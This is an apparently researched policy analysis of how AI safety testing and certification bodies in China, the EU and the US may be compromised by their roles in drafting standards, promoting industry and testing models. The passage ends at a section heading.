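The certificates from CESI and CAICT are voluntary, but interim measures in force since August 2023 require generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By June 2025 the regulator had registered 401 generative models, more than 70% of them for specific industries, according to CESI.

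The technical basis for filing is now the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but its introduction ties it to filing and registration, so providers take a risk by ignoring it. It lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of content contrary to "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and the second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three deal with commercial violations, the rights of other people, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical information.

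Whoever carries out the safety assessment needs four collections of test material:

| Test material | Minimum size | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination |
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each risk in the first two groups, 20 for each of the others |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each risk in the first two groups |
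| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, including China's political system, history and culture |

The main pass mark requires at least 90% of sampled answers to contain none of the 31 risks. The tester must use the model's raw output, before any filtering. For training data, at least 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 98% in an automatic check of at least a tenth of the data. Developers may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

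The 90% mark is a single average over all 31 risks, a drafting choice that, on the definition alone, could let a model fail one risk completely and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a core-values risk may account for only 50. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50, and to no others, would score 97.5%. For a risk in the last three groups, where the minimum is 20 questions, it would score 99%. The minimum quotas add up to 1,130 questions, so whoever builds the bank also decides what the remaining 870 are about.

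The Standardization Administration of China also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again. This is sensible if the developer doesn't reuse the same questions for the assessment. The standard calls for monthly updates to the test bank, which reduce the risk of reuse.

The foreword lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of which are companies. CESI comes first again, followed by the national computer emergency response centre. The Shanghai centre and all six joint leaders of the 2023 team took part, as did DeepSeek, MiniMax, Ant, Kuaishou and NetEase. Tencent and CAICT are not on the list. The state bodies include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a national centre for cybersecurity review and certification.

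The published drafts show at least one change of scope. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an early draft of the technical document that the standard developed from mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard did not mention them, and the final text names neither danger among its 31 risks. Companies may have asked for the cut, or officials may have thought that nobody could test for such risks yet. Outsiders can see the change because the committee published a draft for comment in May 2024, but the drafts don't identify who wanted it.

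In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under the industry ministry, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said that existing frameworks could not handle complex safety problems and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help it comply. The benchmark will combine automated attacks and stress tests with human oversight, and will cover six areas, including content safety and privacy.

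The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, which the centre helped to draft. If the lists are the same, any gap in the standard will also be in the benchmark. Some of the companies that join the project will be ones the benchmark is meant to test. The call for applications went out on a Monday, with a Tuesday deadline. If that meant the next day, only organisations that already knew about the project could have applied in time.

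### Legal safeguards and official reasons

China's Regulations on Certification and Accreditation, which the State Council issued in 2003 and has since amended, require a certification body to obtain government approval and to work objectively, independently, openly and fairly. It may not have a relationship of interest with an administrative organ, take funding that could affect its impartiality, or share assets or management with a client.

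The China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) provides a second check by accrediting laboratories and certifiers against international standards. A laboratory has to identify risks to its impartiality, including those from its relationships, and a product certifier needs a procedure for complaints and appeals. CNAS recognises a laboratory only for the tests on its accreditation schedule, so a buyer should check whether the schedule covers large models.

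It is uncertain how far these rules protect anyone who relies on an AI certificate. The regulations govern certification, but CESI and CAICT mostly call their AI programmes assessments or evaluations, even when the company receives a certificate. If the ban on ties with administrative organs did apply in full, an institute directly under a ministry would have to explain how it complies. The regulations also do not forbid a certifier from helping to write the standard it applies.

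It is normal in China for one body to combine these roles. The China Software Testing Center, also officially named as a promotion centre for software and chips under the industry ministry, has a laboratory, a certification arm and an assessment arm. It calls itself a third party. It also offers consulting and publicity, helps match suppliers with buyers, and reports taking part in more than 100 national and industry standards.

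Chinese law and policy encourage joint drafting. The Standardization Law requires the committees that draft voluntary standards to represent the interested parties broadly. The ministries' 2024 guidelines on AI standards treat openness and collaboration as principles and call for drafters to stay close to industry. The testing standard's drafters said it was needed because Chinese and foreign institutions had produced more than a hundred large models and evaluation leaderboards, and users could not easily tell which products were good.

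None of this requires the tester to belong to the ministry responsible for the industry's growth. That ministry's targets count new standards and the companies that use them, so it gets no credit when a model fails. But a ministry that wants state-owned enterprises to buy Chinese models also needs those enterprises to trust the test results, and a whitelist that included bad models would soon lose its value.

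The internet regulator offers some separation, since it handles filing and is not part of the industry ministry. But it jointly issued the 2024 guidelines for building up AI industry standards, it helped to guide the alliance that CAICT runs, and CESI is listed first among the drafters of the standard it relies on. The standard's translators at Georgetown University also suggest that its stricter measures may be hard to enforce while Chinese developers are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

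## European Union: certifying bodies that sit on the standards committees

In the European Union, several organisations share the work that CESI can do almost alone in China. But a certifier's staff may sit on the committee that writes the standards, and EU law lists this as one way for a certifier to stay competent.

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing, and systems that keep regulated products safe. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimates that high-risk systems make up 10 to 15% of all AI. Three examples show how the rules work: a program that ranks job applicants, a face-recognition system that picks people out of a crowd, and software that looks for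 tumours in medical scans.

### From a request to a standard with legal force

Under the Act, all three systems must meet the same general requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For instance, after a maker has reduced a system's risks, the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail.

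The European Commission described how the AI standards are written in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, before the AI Act passed, from CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It amended the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. The request covers conformity assessment as well as technical requirements, so committee members help decide how assessors should work and what systems must do. The committee's working groups write a draft, anyone may comment on it through a national body during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.

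If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, but not before, a maker who follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

The Commission has more power to refuse a standard than to shape one. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or draft. The Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content as long as a standard matches the law. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. The officials' checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. If the Commission applies those criteria strictly,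 committee members will gain less from vague clauses later.

The Commission used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards. EY works for several companies in the industry and takes part in JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a possible conflict of interest. The Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards, and it now relies on its own staff. The AI Act doesn't stop a JTC 21 participant from certifying systems against the standards it helped to write.

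### When an outside body has to check the system

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants can check it without an outside assessor. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, it prescribes "internal control", in which the maker examines its own quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system complies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas later.

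Face recognition falls under biometrics, the eighth area. A maker of a biometric system who has fully applied the cited standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the Commission has cited no standard, or the maker has followed only part of one, the maker must use a notified body. When the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

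The tumour software follows the procedure in the EU's medical device law, which usually requires a notified body for software of this kind. Other product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards do the assessment themselves. When the European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026, they confirmed that putting high-risk AI into such a product does not automatically require a notified body to assess it.

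Notified bodies will assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need an outside check, but few others. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many systems they will assess. Corporate Europe Observatory calls self-assessment for most systems an important win for industry lobbyists.

When a notified body is involved, it reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents, and may ask for the training and testing data. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must run tests itself. Its certificate lasts up to four years for systems in the eight listed areas and up to five for AI in products. Providers should also be able to appeal its decisions, according to *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale.

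These procedures give certifiers mixed incentives on the committee. In biometrics, finished standards will let makers do without a notified body, so a certifier that helps to finish them may lose customers. It could gain from a standard that is late, or so demanding that makers apply only part of it, but it could also gain from a clear standard that makes each assessment quicker. There is no evidence that any certifier has acted on these incentives.

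A gap in the standard matters more for a program that ranks job applicants, because no outside assessor checks it before sale. Suppose the standard requires tests for bias by sex but not by age. A notified body might notice the omission and ask about it. A maker checking its own program has less reason to, and the problem may surface only when an authority investigates or a rejected applicant complains.

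### Where the independence rules draw the line

*Article 28* of the Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, appoints and monitors certifying bodies. The authority must have no conflict of interest with those bodies. It may not do the work that they do or sell consultancy, and the officials who decide on an appointment cannot be the ones who assessed the applicant. A member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body.

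*Article 31*, published with the 2026 amendments on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets the rules for certifiers. A notified body must be independent of the maker whose system it assesses, of the maker's competitors, and of anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who is. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement, "in particular" consultancy. The body must document and follow procedures that protect impartiality throughout the organisation.

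Paragraph 12 requires a notified body to "take part directly, or be represented in, European standardisation organisations", or else to make sure that it knows the relevant standards and keeps up to date with them. The purpose is evidently to ensure that certifiers are competent. A certifier can send its own expert to a committee, rely on a representative such as a trade association, or study the standards from outside. One that worries about assessing systems against standards it helped to write can therefore stay outside and still comply.

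Read together, these paragraphs restrict only involvement with particular systems and their makers. Suppose an engineer at a notified body helps JTC 21 decide how to measure whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes on people with darker skin, and a year later her employer uses that measure to certify a system. Paragraph 12 treats taking part in standards work as a proper way to keep up with standards, so it would be odd to read the ban on conflicting activities as covering ordinary committee work like hers.

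If the engineer spoke in the committee on behalf of a client that makes face-recognition systems, she would be breaking the rule against representing makers. If she were paid to show the client how to pass, she would be doing consultancy. The case is less clear if somebody from the client asks her over coffee what the clause was meant to cover, and she explains. That would be a normal conversation between two committee members, but it could also give one maker advice that its competitors lack, and Article 31 has no test for telling the two apart.

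Article 31 also leaves some obvious precautions to the certifiers. Notifying authorities must keep the people who assess apart from the people who decide, but Article 31 has no similar rule separating a certifier's standards drafters from its assessors. A certifier could adopt one as part of its impartiality procedures, and a notifying authority could ask to see it. Nor does Article 31 require a certifier to tell its clients or the public which standards its staff helped to write. The ban on development work covers the notified body, its managers and its assessors, but does not mention other companies in the same group. If a sister company advised the client, the general ban on conflicting activities might still apply, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

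Paragraph 12 also requires notified bodies to take part in a group that coordinates their work. That could reduce the advantage of certifiers who took part in drafting, if they tell the others what they know about unclear clauses. The group could equally settle on a lenient reading and spread it across Europe.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those obligations would have started. The legislators said compliance was harder than they had expected because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and conformity assessment.

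| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| The eight listed areas, including employment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators also simplified AI Act designation for certifiers already appointed under product laws, such as those that assess medical devices. Where a product law provides for it, a single application and assessment can cover both that law and the AI Act. A body appointed under several product laws has to apply for AI Act designation only once. This saves time, but the legislators intended the level of scrutiny to stay the same.

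In the meantime, bodies appointed under product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, from 27 July 2026 to 27 January 2028. This period ends about six months before the obligations for products begin. In the Act as passed in 2024, the conditions included an earlier check that the body met several of the Article 31 rules, including those on independence and consultancy. Makers who want certificates early can use this route, but a body that wants to keep assessing AI after January 2028 will need a full designation.

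Certifiers had argued for something similar in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2025), a position paper from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. The paper favoured having these bodies assess AI in medical devices under the Act's existing provision for product certifiers, with their software categories extended to cover the Act's requirements. There are good reasons for this, since these bodies already know medical software and a shortage of assessors would keep useful devices off the market. It also suits Team-NB's members, who would keep their customers. The paper's similarity to the Omnibus doesn't show that one caused the other.

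The legislators explained the delay without saying how many notified bodies had been designated. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists each body by the law under which a member state has designated it. Anyone who needs an AI Act certificate can check there whether a certifier is designated under the Act, because a well-known certifier may be designated only under other laws.

In February 2026 the Commission reported that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act and that development was continuing. In July the legislators still described the preparation of the standards as delayed. Until the Commission cites one, a face-recognition company cannot rely on harmonised standards to choose internal control, even if it has carefully followed the drafts.

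The Omnibus also gave the Commission a double role. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many uses, like those behind chatbots) or on one from the same corporate group. The Commission is now responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need before sale. It also requests the standards, observes the drafting and decides which standards to cite. It doesn't draft the standards or take fees for promoting a company's products, so the self-review threat is weaker than at CESI. But an assessment that exposed a weak standard would also cast doubt on the Commission's decision to cite it. Few systems are likely to take this route, since companies assess most systems themselves.

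### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct one for its January 2025 investigation, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It added people whom others had clearly described as involved and a few it found through conference biographies and similar pages. It also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting.

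| Affiliation | People found | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The group found four current Microsoft employees, four from IBM, four from Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google.

The count has gaps because it relies on what people say about themselves online, and the group could not confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the real number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 in the sample were genuine members, the corporate and consultancy share would be between 39% (if none of the other 57 came from such firms) and 68% (if all of them did). The sample alone therefore does not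 prove a majority, but the Commission's reply supports one. It acknowledged that industry was still the majority of participants and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards.

Thirteen months later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Its claim drew on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 had sent members in March 2025. The result may differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's because the membership had changed, company staff were less likely to answer, or the two surveys classified consultants differently. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independents, only 38% of its sample would have come from industry, which is roughly consistent with the Commission's claim. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because the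 questionnaire results are on a platform that only members and a few officials can open.

Consultants are a difficult category because they do not have to disclose publicly who pays them. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to gain a voice in the national standards bodies of countries where the companies have no office.

There is no public count of JTC 21 members who work for certifying bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory identified two people from DEKRA, a large German testing and certification company, but counted them among the corporations and gave no separate figure for certifiers. According to the Commission, the committee's platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A researcher could search LinkedIn again for the names of known certifiers, but would miss anyone who doesn't list their membership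 on their profile.

Counting the certifiers on a committee would only partly show their influence, which depends on who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there follow the subject and at most five write the standards. The two people from DEKRA might have written whole chapters or none. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said the writing often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so whoever already has an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. A certifier with a ready-made assessment method has a similar advantage.

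Working groups consist of individual experts, but the national standards bodies cast the votes, and each forms its position in its own committee. A multinational with offices in five countries can join five of these committees. One expert recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions in a meeting, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A certifying group with subsidiaries across Europe could also join through several countries, though nobody has reported one doing so. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and on BSI's committee in Britain, 2 of the 89 came from civil society.

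### Microsoft's office and the contested management standard

In February 2024, as the AI Act was nearing adoption, Microsoft and Ireland's standards body, NSAI, hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. A Microsoft employee headed the Irish delegation. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, and that Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. When asked whether holding the meeting at Microsoft's office was a conflict of interest, the Commission didn't say whether it saw one. It answered that the host body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath.

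The meeting's venue is little evidence of influence on the text, because delegation heads must convey the position their national body has agreed, and nobody has identified a clause that changed in Dublin. But the venue did make one of the regulated companies the committee's host, which is what accountants call a familiarity threat.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is better evidence of what companies wanted and whether they got it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European work. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt the international text. Other members objected that it dealt with organisations, while the AI Act regulates products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation,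 whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy the Act's requirement on quality management.

The companies' preferred text did not become the European standard, so the objections and the Commission's review seem to have worked. But the argument took more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay. The outcome also depended on a difference that experts could see by comparing two public documents. A certifier's influence over one test method would be much harder to detect.

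### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management and conformity assessment. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not receive the minutes directly and held nothing showing the affiliations. It had explained in January that the minutes were on the committee's platform, which some Commission officials can access.

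By then the group had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the process of writing them should be open. In 2024, in a case brought by the non-profit Public.Resource.Org, the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The Commission answered that the ruling applies to a standard only once the Commission has cited it. It said that minutes and drafts are not law, and that it must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

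European Ombudsman Anjinho took a middle position on the law in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She pointed out that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process, and asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards organisations more open.

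In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account, would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

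The finding clears the Commission of maladministration in its supervision. It does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, and the inquiry was not about certifiers. Until CEN and CENELEC publish affiliations, the buyer of a certified system will have no official way to learn whether the certifier helped write the standard.

### Proposals for reform

EU law gives a formal place in standard-setting to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, and the EU helps to pay for their participation. ANEC, the consumer organisation, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade union confederation ETUC receives €366,000. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the small-business organisation convenes the working group that is writing the standards on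 risk management and conformity assessment. These groups therefore have some control over the agenda, including on the standard that matters most to certifiers.

The four organisations don't have votes. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, acknowledged that participation was wider than usual but said its impact would be clear only after the voting. She also pointed out that the four have no automatic right to join the international committees where many of the texts originate, and would need twice the resources to do so.

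In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for CEN and CENELEC to disclose experts' affiliations, for consultants to declare their clients, for the committees to publish minutes and working documents, and for the Commission to do more to balance the interests represented. It took the Commission's rules for its own expert groups as a model.

The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which no company that makes AI systems could do, so applying the rule to the committee would deprive it of the expertise it needs. This is a reasonable argument against excluding people with an interest, including notified bodies, but a poor one against naming them. China's testing standard names its drafters, and AI companies still took part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN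 and CENELEC's business model. That concern is more plausible for publishing drafts, which compete with a product the organisations sell, than for publishing a list of employers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed moving some decisions out of the standards committees. The Commission could write its own "common specifications", which the Act allows as a fallback, to cover safety and rights concerns that the harmonised standards miss. A public benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Its tests would add substance to standards that mostly deal with procedures and documents, and would give outsiders an independent check on a certifier's verdicts. As of February 2026, the Commission was not planning any common specifications, but it will reconsider if CEN and CENELEC deliver standards that fail its review.

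## United States: the NIST consortium and the government's testing centre

The United States already has a public institute that tests AI models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute would like Europe to have. It is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical guidance. NIST also runs a consortium in which companies, universities and other organisations work out methods for testing AI. Neither the centre nor the consortium certifies anything, so companies cannot get a certificate from them like the one CAICT gave Autohome. But NIST develops test methods with AI companies and also tests some of those companies' models.

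The centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### How the consortium works

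NIST founded the consortium in February 2024 and brought in more than 280 organisations. In May 2026, it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the title, and widened its goals to include innovation and the promotion of American AI. The consortium doesn't examine anyone's products, so promoting American AI is a less awkward goal for it than it would be for an examiner.

According to NIST's application page, an organisation applies to join by sending a letter describing the role it wants, its expertise, and the products, data or models it would contribute. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. NIST screens applicants, accepts them on a first-come, first-served basis, and signs a cooperative research and development agreement with each one. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint work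 but can't pay its partner.

NIST expects members to contribute expertise in fields ranging from security to economics and psychometrics, along with models, data, infrastructure and workshop space. In return, members take part in the research and see the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes. They also learn early how the government is thinking about measurement, which is probably worth more to a developer than the other benefits.

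Taking applicants in order of arrival prevents NIST from picking favourites, but it doesn't balance the interests represented. A large AI company has staff who watch for government notices and a model to offer, while a patients' charity may have neither.

NIST also restricts what members say in public. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their membership only in a fixed text, which includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". They must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The fixed text stops a company from presenting membership as NIST's approval, which could mislead buyers who can't easily tell a partner from a certified supplier. But the rules also make it hard for members to say publicly that a draft is too weak.

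Each organisation's agreement must name everyone who takes part, even informally, so NIST already has the kind of list that Corporate Europe Observatory tried to piece together from LinkedIn for the European committee. Publishing it would take very little work.

### From a zero draft to a standard

Six task groups do the consortium's work:

| Task group | What it does |
|---|---|
| Zero drafts | Writes early drafts of standards for testing and validating AI systems |
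| Annotation for risks and validity | Builds tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA test programme |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identifies the most important gaps in the science of evaluation |
| BENGAL | Works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on faults in language models used for intelligence analysis |
| Documentation cards | Writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
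| Chemical and biological security | Shares methods for measuring AI risks in these fields |

A "zero draft" is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with interested organisations, makes as thorough as possible, and submits to a private standards body. Private bodies write most formal standards in the United States, so the text has no official standing when it leaves NIST. The standards body's committee can keep, rewrite or drop it. The text becomes a formal standard only if the body approves the result.

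Kris Shrishak described how, in the European committee, whoever arrives with a written policy can supply the starting text. A zero draft gives a standards body a starting text that a public agency has edited, which is probably better than one company's internal rules. But a company can argue its case twice, first in the consortium and then in the standards body, while a university that wins an argument at NIST may not have the staff to defend the same clause in another committee. If NIST publishes the zero draft, anyone can at least compare it with the final standard and ask why a clause changed.

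CAISSI is not known to test models against a finished standard that consortium members wrote, so the self-review threat is weaker than at CESI. The closest overlap is in chemical and biological security, where a company could help shape the task group's method for measuring risks, then supply a model to CAISSI, which tests for threats to national security.

In its *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, the contract for companies that submit a system, NIST agrees not to use its ARIA programme to test systems for oversight, reporting or certification. This gives companies a reason to submit systems that might do badly, but customers get no certification to rely on.

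### Testing agreements with five companies

The centre tests models under separate agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covering joint research on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks, according to SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

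Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the five companies, were also in the consortium when it started. It is unclear whether xAI belongs to it. NIST did not list the members when it renamed the consortium, and it gave notice that existing members might have to sign amended agreements (NIST, 2026), so some founding members may have left.

Under the testing agreements, the centre can evaluate a model before and after its release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards.

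Much less is public about the terms that would protect the centre's independence. Outsiders don't know whether a company can delay a report or ask for changes, how long the centre must keep a finding confidential, who decides when the two sides dispute a result, or what changed in the renegotiation. The public announcements would be the same whether a contract gave the centre the final say on all of these matters or on none.

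Companies have good reasons for some of the secrecy, since an unreleased model is a trade secret. Tests also need to stay secret, because developers could train on them. The centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for secure computation between organisations, to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). If this works, the centre might be able to test a model without holding a copy or showing the company the questions, but that would not settle who may publish the result.

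### What gives a finding force

The centre does not block releases or issue formal passes based on its test results. It describes its agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", so the first effect of a finding depends on whether the developer is willing to fix the problem. A published finding can also influence customers, investors and legislators.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. He feared that foreign intelligence services might obtain the models and that the models could be used in cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*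 (2026) reports that the government then worked with the company on security before the models came back.

Lutnick's department is also the centre's parent, and he used export powers, which are separate from AI testing. It is not public whether any test by the centre prompted the order. But after June every developer knew that the department could take a model off the market within days, which may make it hard to turn down a "voluntary" test. The same power could make the centre's staff more careful about what they put in writing, since a finding might now lead to a company losing a product.

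### The centre's other duties

When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, his department gave it several jobs besides testing. It was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It was also to represent American interests abroad and guard against what the department called burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technology by foreign governments. It was to evaluate American systems and those of "adversaries", and to check the latter for possible backdoors.

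A point of contact needs good relations with the companies it deals with. Good relations make access easier to arrange, but they add a familiarity threat, because a developer who is unhappy with a test can complain to the office that conducted it.

The duty to resist foreign regulation conflicts more directly with testing. If the centre found that an American chatbot gives useful help with a cyberattack, a European official could cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules, and the centre would then have to argue against rules that its own evidence supported. Staff who foresee this have a reason to soften the finding or leave it unpublished. There is no public evidence that they have done so, although withholding a finding would leave no public evidence.

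For Chinese models, by contrast, the centre has an incentive to publicise its findings. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the centre for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones, and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Budd, a Republican, cited two reports, from September 2025 and May 2026, both about the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

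The reports may be accurate. DeepSeek releases the weights of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so any laboratory with enough computing power can rerun the tests and expose an unfair comparison. Outsiders can't do this for an unreleased American model, so the conflict of interest does most harm there. A reader who sees only the reports on DeepSeek could also wrongly conclude that the American models had passed every test.

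### The June order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a different process for testing the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order did not mention the centre.

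Under the order, the three agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is over the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. The text rules out any compulsory licence, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs.

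This moved the main judgment from a standards agency to an intelligence agency, which was sensitive because of NIST's past trouble with the NSA over a cryptography standard. It also created a double role within the government. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party qualified to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

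These research centres don't depend on developers for money, so they would have no stake in which models the government designates, but they do depend on the government. Liu counts their ties with the agencies running the benchmark as an advantage, because their staff already have secure buildings and relevant experience. Under the accountants' categories, the same ties are a familiarity threat, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose who checks the NSA. The assessors would probably be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but less independent of the officials whose thresholds they examined.

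### The end of public reports

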